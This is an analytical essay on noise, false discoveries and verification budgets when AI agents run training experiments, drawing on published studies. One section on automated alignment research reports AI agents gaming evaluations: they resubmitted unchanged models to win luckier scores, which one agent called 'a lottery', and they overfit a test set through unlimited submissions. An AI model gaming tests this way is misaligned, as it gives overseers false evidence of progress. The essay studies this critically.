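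Researchers first treated the second stage as a replication and judged each marker on the new participants alone. Skol and colleagues argued in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) that combining the data from both stages detects more real effects than replication alone.

The same method works for training runs. Suppose a laboratory retests the 80 changes that the eight-run plan accepts at 5%. If it judges them on the fresh runs alone, about 20 real improvements and two useless changes pass. If it instead averages all 16 runs per side and requires a gain of 2.71 standard errors, 23 real improvements pass, still with about two useless changes.

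The threshold of 2.71 accounts for each survivor's good first score. If the laboratory applied an ordinary 5% test to the pooled runs, 40% of the useless survivors would pass, or about 19 changes instead of two. The winner's curse still inflates the pooled average, so the recorded gain should come from the fresh runs alone.

Pooling helps less when the screen uses few runs. In the plan with one screening run and eight confirmation runs per side, it adds only about one real improvement to the 25. Pooling is also harder if the screen uses shorter training runs than the confirmation, because the two sets of scores measure different things. Genetic studies have a similar problem when an effect differs between the two groups of participants, and some of their methods combine the stages' test statistics instead of the raw data.

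### Many small tests or a few large ones?

In the running example, no idea improves the score by more than σ. If a few ideas improve it far more, a laboratory can find them with very noisy tests. Suppose one idea in a thousand improves the score by 6σ. A test with one run per side and a threshold of three standard errors detects such an idea 89% of the time. A laboratory that tested 8,000 ideas this way would find about seven of the eight large improvements and gain about 43σ from them. The eight-run plan at a 5% threshold gains only 32σ from its 32 ordinary improvements, and its 1,000 ideas would include just one of the large ones.

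*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies this choice for online companies, which test a change to a website by showing it to a random group of users and must divide a fixed number of users among their ideas. A few large tests are best if most of the total gain comes from typical ideas, but many small tests are better if it comes from rare, unpredictable successes.

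Whether to run many small tests or fewer large ones depends on how quickly very large gains become rare. Suppose the chance of a gain above x falls in proportion to 1/x^h, where h is the *tail exponent*. A small test with n users can detect only gains above some multiple of its standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n. The expected value of the gains it can detect is proportional to n^((h − 1)/2). When h is 3, this value is proportional to n, so splitting one test into two half-sized tests of different ideas leaves the total unchanged. When h is 2, it is proportional to √n. A test with a quarter of the users then has half the expected value, but four times as many tests can be run, so the total doubles. When h is above 3, one larger test is better than several smaller ones.

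In *A/B Testing*, an earlier version of the same work, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) estimated h from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. The typical experiment had about 20 million users. Even within this one company, the best test size depended on the measure. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, h was 1.15, far below 3, and running 20% more tests with fewer users each would have raised the expected gains by about 18%. For two measures of long-term use, h was about 4, which favours large tests.

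Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing result elsewhere, especially to newer products. They also note that faulty experiments can produce a few huge apparent gains that look like a fat tail, so they removed every experiment that showed signs of a fault. In automated research, leaked test answers could have the same effect, and a laboratory that mistook these gains for rare breakthroughs would make its tests too small.

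There is little evidence about the tail for changes to training programs. In the nine-agent search on Karpathy's task, two of the seven accepted changes produced about three quarters of the total gain, as expected with a fat tail. But seven changes are far too few to estimate h, and the large gains came first, so they may have been easy improvements that a later search would not find again.

When gains follow a bell curve, very small tests are nearly worthless because their results are too noisy to change the decision. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company with 1,000 branches considering a change it expects to be harmful. The value of each extra branch in the test rises until the test has 18 branches, and then falls. The best test has between 110 and 430 branches, depending on the cost of testing. A conventional calculation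 for 80% power gives 890 because it leaves out that cost and the company's prior beliefs about the change.

In this model, the company should also drop the usual 5% threshold and adopt a change whenever its best estimate of the true gain is above zero, since a change with no effect does no harm. A training laboratory has reason to be stricter because a false win can cause lock-in and makes the program more complicated.

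### New seeds or new implementations?

A laboratory has to decide what to repeat before it divides runs between ideas. It can train one program with several seeds, or ask agents to write several programs for the same idea and train each once. Ning and colleagues apply a standard formula from survey sampling to this choice.

Suppose agents write J programs for an idea and train each with K seeds. Let σ_M be the standard deviation between programs written for the same idea, and σ_R the standard deviation between seeds of the same program. The variance of the idea's average score is

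σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra programs shrink both. If writing and checking a program costs c_M and one training run costs c_R, the total cost is J(c_M + Kc_R). For a fixed total cost, the variance is smallest when the number of seeds per program is

K* = (σ_R/σ_M) × √(c_M/c_R)

More seeds are therefore worthwhile when seeds vary a lot compared with programs, or when programs are expensive compared with training runs.

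Ning and colleagues estimated these quantities for their two kinds of agent on small classification tasks. Writing and checking a program took 2.6 times as long as a training run for the limited agent and 3.7 times as long for the freer one. Results varied more than twice as much between programs as between seeds, so a second seed would have been worthwhile only if those ratios had exceeded about 13 and 9.5, respectively. The optimal number of seeds per program, K*, comes to about 0.6 and 0.9, so one seed per program was best.

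Training a language model usually takes more compute than writing the code, which also favours one seed per program. But seed noise can be much larger than it was on those small tasks. If the standard deviation across seeds were three times that across programs, and writing a program took as much compute as a training run, the best number of seeds per program would be three.

The formula applies when the laboratory wants to know how good an idea is on average, whoever implements it. If the laboratory plans to keep one particular program, only that program's seeds matter. A sensible approach is to screen an idea with different programs and then confirm the chosen program with many seeds.

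Ning and colleagues also tried a small two-stage search over programs, which started with one program for each of four ideas and then gave the two leading ideas four more each. With the freer agent, the chosen idea fell short of the best one by 0.41 accuracy points with one program per idea and by 0.27 with five per idea, or 20 in total. The two-stage search used 12 programs and fell short by 0.32. With the limited agent, five programs per idea did no better than one. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

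### What if the screen measures the wrong thing?

Labs often screen with shorter training runs or smaller models. Running more seeds makes such a screen more precise, but it cannot correct the results if ideas rank differently in short runs than in long ones.

Testing several changes in the same runs saves compute during screening. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) tested five settings at once in a training program adapted from Karpathy's: model depth, model width, learning rate, batch size, and how early the learning rate starts to fall. It used 16 of the 32 possible combinations of high and low values, chosen so that each setting was high in eight runs and low in the other eight. The same 16 runs therefore gave an eight-against-eight comparison for every setting, while five separate tests of that size would have used 80 runs.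 Any laboratory whose changes can run in the same program can save runs this way, though a change's measured effect is then its average effect across the other settings.

The effects depended strongly on training length. Doubling the batch size raised the loss by 0.185 after two minutes, 0.082 after five and 0.035 after ten. The best recipe from the ten-minute screen had a loss of 1.089, compared with 1.096 for a larger model. After an hour, the larger model had the lower loss, at 0.975 compared with 0.984. Both differences were much larger than the variation between seeds, so running more seeds at ten minutes would only have made a laboratory more certain of a choice that was wrong for longer training.

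The ranking also changed with the hardware. On a second computer with a different GPU, the recipe that had won the ten-minute screen came last of four. The larger model led on both computers after 24 hours, but each recipe was run only twice per computer.

Small models can also mislead because their rankings can depend on the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 125 million parameters to rank data sets chosen in 23 different ways, then compared the ranking with that of a well-tuned model with a billion parameters. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the rankings disagreed badly. In one case, a slight increase in its learning rate reversed the order of two data sets, even with results averaged over three seeds.

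Wang and colleagues explain this with a single training step. The step changes the loss by roughly

−η × (alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature)

where η is the learning rate, alignment measures how far training on the data pushes the model in a useful direction, and curvature measures how quickly that direction stops being useful. When η is small, the first term dominates and the ranking reflects the data. When η is larger, the second term can reverse the ranking. They therefore trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The *rank correlation* between the two models, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, then rose above 0.95.

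A screen whose scores correlate strongly with final results may still rank close rivals poorly. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared the accuracy of image models after one pass through the training data with their accuracy after 50. The rank correlation was 0.93 for a group of 20 designs spread over three data sets of different difficulty. It was 0.50 for another group, whose designs were all tested on the same easy data set and differed by only 0.7 points in final accuracy. The screen separated easy data from hard data but was much worse at ranking similar designs, which a late-stage search has to do.

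The number of candidates also affects how far a rank correlation can be trusted. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. But it compared only five settings, so the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent settings. The small model also did well with high learning rates that could make the large one overfit.

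A screen that misses many real improvements can be worth using if its runs are short enough. Suppose a screening run takes a tenth as long as a full run, has the same noise, and reveals only half of the real improvements. If the laboratory screens each idea with five short runs per side and confirms the survivors with 18 full runs per side, it finds about 46 real improvements, compared with 31 when it screens with full runs. That advantage disappears if one idea in ten looks good in short runs but has no effect in long ones, because those ideas use up the confirmation runs. Confirmation has to use full-length runs, because short runs would let the same ideas through again.

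A laboratory can measure this problem before a search by training a few dozen candidates at both lengths and comparing the rankings. These candidates have to be as close to one another as the ones the laboratory will later need to separate.

### Should a laboratory reserve a fixed share for replication?

The main argument for reserving compute for confirmation is that agents otherwise spend it on new ideas. In the 20-agent GitSwarm search, four fifths of the program versions ran only once. The laboratory can also set the reserve without knowing its base rate or typical gain in advance. In the table of best designs, confirmation took between 38% and 58% of the runs, although the base rate varied by a factor of 20 and the gain by a factor of four. Reserving half would have been close to the best choice in every row.

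Nguyen makes a similar case from experience with coding agents. Each screen took about an hour and could not reliably rank the variants. Ranking them would have taken about 830 runs per variant, more than the 512 used in the larger confirmation tests. Nguyen concludes that screens should stay small and that the number of confirmations limits how much a laboratory can learn.

A fixed share for confirmation can be too large, because some searches need much less. If real improvements gained 4σ, two confirmation runs per side would be enough, and confirmation would need only about a fifth of the budget. A fixed half would then make the laboratory repeat results that were already clear. Reserving compute for confirmation also doesn't correct a screen that ranks ideas wrongly, unless the laboratory spends it on longer runs or larger models instead of more seeds.

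The supply of test tasks may limit confirmation more than compute does. Nguyen's confirmations used up test tasks as well as computing time. The experiments had already used 479 of the 579 suitable tasks. The remaining 100 came from only six software projects, with 68 from a single one, so they could not support another confirmation under Nguyen's rules. A laboratory in that position needs new test tasks before it can use more compute for confirmation.

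A reasonable compromise is to reserve half of the budget for confirmation at first and adjust that share as confirmations finish. If most survivors pass easily, the laboratory can shorten the confirmations and move runs to screening. If very few pass, it should check whether its screen ranks ideas correctly before it adds seeds, because a low base rate or a misleading screen could each cause this. Running a small random sample of rejected ideas at full length can help distinguish the two causes, because a misleading screen leaves more real improvements among the rejects.

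## Do false discoveries cancel the gain from adding researchers?

False discoveries limit the gain but do not cancel it. In the running example, extra researchers bring more confirmed improvements up to a point and almost none after it. That point depends mainly on how large the remaining gains are. Extra researchers slow progress only if the laboratory tests every idea they propose.

### Where does the curve flatten?

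Suppose each automated researcher proposes 100 ideas in the time the laboratory takes to use its 16,000 training runs. One idea in twenty improves the score by σ, as before. The laboratory screens the ideas, using little compute on each, and confirms the survivors with fresh runs. For each number of ideas, it chooses the best split between screening and confirmation. It allows at most a tenth of its accepted changes to be false.

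| Researchers | Ideas tested | Real improvements among them | Real improvements confirmed | Training runs per confirmed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 500 | 25 | 22 | 730 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 530 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 31 | 520 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 200 | 28 | 570 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 300 | 19 | 840 |
| 80 | 8,000 | 400 | 0 | none confirmed |

The first five researchers are limited by their supply of ideas, and the laboratory confirms nearly every real improvement they propose. The next five add eight confirmed improvements, and the ten after that add one. With 80 researchers, testing every idea with one run per side of the comparison uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for confirmation. A laboratory that tests about 2,000 ideas and queues the rest still confirms 31 improvements, however many researchers it adds.

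Extra researchers can still help if they discard weak ideas before any training. The illustrative filter from earlier keeps 80% of real improvements and 20% of useless ideas. If about 135 researchers proposed 13,500 ideas, the laboratory would test the 3,100 that pass this filter and confirm about 120 real improvements, four times as many as without it. A filter that keeps 57% of real improvements and 43% of useless ideas would raise the total only to about 40. Once compute is scarce, the value of extra researchers therefore depends on how well they predict which experiments will succeed.

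### Can a laboratory skip verification?

The argument for worrying less about false discoveries is that a useless change, by definition, does not lower the score. If keeping it also has no drawbacks, the laboratory loses nothing by accepting it. The next table shows what this implies, assuming that gains and losses are additive.

| Plan for 16,000 runs | Real improvements accepted | Useless changes accepted | Net gain if useless changes cost nothing | Net gain if each costs 0.1σ | Net gain if a third of the useless ideas instead lower the score by σ |
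|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per side, accept any gain | 304 | 3,800 | 304σ | −76σ | −303σ |
| One run per side, 5% test | 70 | 380 | 70σ | 32σ | 46σ |
| Eight runs per side, 5% test | 32 | 48 | 32σ | 27σ | 32σ |
| Two runs per side, then 18 to confirm | 31 | 4 | 31σ | 31σ | 31σ |

If useless changes do no harm, the least careful plan is by far the best. But if a third of the useless ideas are harmful instead, that plan makes the program much worse, because it accepts twice as many harmful changes as real improvements. The one-run plan with a 5% test is less sensitive to such harm. It beats the verified plan even with the harmful ideas included, and loses its advantage only when each useless change sets the program back by about a tenth of σ.

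A loss of 0.1σ from a single change is almost impossible to measure, since detecting it would take about 1,240 runs per side. But the 380 useless changes together would lose 38σ, which a handful of runs would reveal. A laboratory can therefore remove unconfirmed changes in batches to check whether its false wins are harmless.

A useless change does harm through the extra code that later agents must work around, any extra computing time, and interactions with later changes. The leaderboard rules for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models, reflect these concerns, since changes are expected to work across model sizes and not significantly bloat the code.

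In Prime Intellect's May experiment, removing unneeded components took about 5% of the runs. The most thorough round of removals saved about 20 steps, a third of the final record's 60-step lead over the human baseline. Changes that once helped can also become unnecessary. In Prime Intellect's August test, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalization method made them useless.

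Noise also matters little while the gains are large, so a young search can verify its main results with very little compute.

### What survived from Karpathy's run?

Karpathy's 700-trial search is the best-known case of changes that still worked in a new setting. Kahn reports that Karpathy applied the roughly 20 changes his agent had kept to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. Training time here means the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and it fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to VentureBeat.

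Luck in the original scores cannot explain this gain, because the larger model needed new training runs. The measure also differed, since the agent had been lowering its loss on validation text and the leaderboard requires a model to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a language benchmark. This partly answers users who worried, when Karpathy released the project, that hundreds of experiments would gradually "spoil" the validation set.

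The result is strong evidence for the 20 changes as a group but weak evidence for any one of them. If none of the 700 had any effect, about six would still have been accepted by chance. If 14 of the 20 were real and contributed equally, each would have cut training time by about 0.8%, and the other six could have been useless without anyone noticing. The larger test's CORE scores can also be noisy, according to the leaderboard's instructions, and neither news report mentions repeat runs.

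Confirming the group was cheap compared with 700 experiments, and it is enough for a laboratory that only wants a faster training program.

Other successes have been checked less thoroughly. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran Karpathy's program overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Kahn's account describes no later test on fresh runs, so the winner's curse may have inflated that figure.

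### What survived in automated alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues working with the AI company Anthropic, describes nine agents that studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers.

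Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But they could submit results to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, picked the best model and used it to train the next one.

The researchers therefore tried the methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, the latter about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made programming results worse. The researchers allowed some re-tuning on the new tasks, so these tests were not completely fresh.

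A trial at larger scale was less encouraging. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report in the technical account that it had scored 0.78, well below the winner's 0.97. So the trial does not show whether the winner would have worked at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the larger model's own preferences, which the method relies on, gave too weak a signal, a problem that more seeds would not fix.

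A follow-up study had better safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents ten known failures to fix, such as deception and flattery of users. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents never saw the questions used to score their methods, and the researchers hid one further benchmark entirely for each failure.

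For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect, all ten would succeed by luck in only about one in a thousand such studies. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one leading method per failure and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held on the larger models, and also in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations that were designed to provoke bad behaviour and had not been used to choose the methods.

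Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is too high. Luck probably mattered less here than in a search for tiny gains, because the winners closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, the main search closed 82% of the gap and Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several searches, so that result is unlikely to be a lucky high score.

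Some agents did try to exploit the noise. Of the 39 methods that used cheating, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

Harmful side effects are harder to rule out. The study rejected a method for reducing general ability only when the resulting model's 95% confidence interval on one of three tests lay entirely below the original model's. On a 200-question test where both models score near 50%, each interval extends about 7 points either way, so the measured drop would have to reach about 14 points. A method that truly lowered the score by 5 points would nearly always pass. Noisier data make it easier for a harmful change to pass this check, whereas they make it harder for a real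 improvement to pass a strict test for improvements.

The evidence is weakest for failures that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. Long experiments allow fewer repeats, but rare failures need more repeats to detect. Mistakes also do more harm in safety research, because a useless safety fix can convince a developer that a dangerous behaviour is gone, while a useless speed-up wastes some code.

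### What happens as the gains shrink?

The compute needed to verify an improvement rises with the inverse square of its size, and total progress is even more sensitive to size. With the best two-stage designs in the running example, 16,000 runs produce a total gain of 246σ if each real improvement is worth 2σ, 31σ if each is worth σ, and 4σ if each is worth σ/2. Each time the size of the improvements halves, the same number of runs yields a quarter as many, each worth half as much, so total progress falls to an eighth.

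This calculation assumes a fixed base rate of good ideas. When good ideas become rarer as a search matures, progress slows even faster than calculated. A laboratory can partly offset the slowdown by reducing noise, for example by comparing programs on shared seeds.

Public records of AI-assisted research mostly leave out failures, so they can't be used to measure how quickly this happens. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted in July that reports of AI contributions to AI research are "biased towards successes". METR had earlier examined the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a timed version of the speedrun that Prime Intellect used. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The average record shortened training by about 4%, but nobody knows how many attempts failed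 for each success.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged their ideas shallow to moderate in depth, though not clearly different from recent human ones. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Reading the code is enough to confirm a bug like that, so extra researchers who look for bugs add value without many training runs.

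Later tests of agents on this contest gave mixed results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described METR's early results as "underwhelming" but added that newer models could change that. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark by the company Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. In Prime Intellect's own step-count version, Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record. The rules and models differed, so these figures do not measure a trend, but they show that poor results from one set of agents are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

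### What does noise add to the compute-bottleneck debate?

Economists who study whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development ask how far extra researchers can replace compute. Forethought uses a standard formula in which the pace of progress depends on both. With compute fixed and unlimited researchers, the pace approaches a ceiling of

2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly researchers substitute for compute, and today's pace depends equally on the two. Epoch AI, which thinks compute could stop such an acceleration early, cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. That puts the ceiling at about six times today's pace. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher.

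The data do not settle the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the progress that adding researchers can produce, while above 1 there is no ceiling. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured total research compute. When they measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing. Whitfill and Wu warn that the data are unreliable and that either model could be wrong.

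Both sides count compute or experiments rather than true results. This doesn't affect the ceiling if each reliable result always needs the same number of runs, because today's pace already reflects those runs. It matters if that number rises as gains shrink. Forethought argues that compute is less of a limit than it seems because a laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. By the calculation above, the laboratory would need three such doublings to maintain its total progress each time the typical gain halved relative to the noise.

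Models of this kind may already include some of the slowdown from false discoveries. Whitfill and Wu's model has one term for ideas becoming harder to find and another for the inefficiency of many researchers working in parallel. If economists estimate those terms from past progress, the estimates reflect past false discoveries, so subtracting a separate penalty for noise would count them twice. The penalty would be justified only if automated researchers test many more ideas per training run than people did, or if gains shrink faster than before.

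Noise more clearly weakens the claim that small experiments can stand in for large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. But in the earlier two-stage search example, making the screening runs a tenth as long raised confirmed improvements only from 31 to 46.

In the running example, researchers who only supply more ideas soon stop being a substitute for compute, which matches the pessimistic estimate. Researchers who can predict results before any training remain useful for much longer. Economists could test which case applies by measuring how often agents' predictions are right as the easy improvements run out. The drop in accuracy in the *Rehearse* experiment suggests that agents may get worse at predicting results when a laboratory most needs good predictions.
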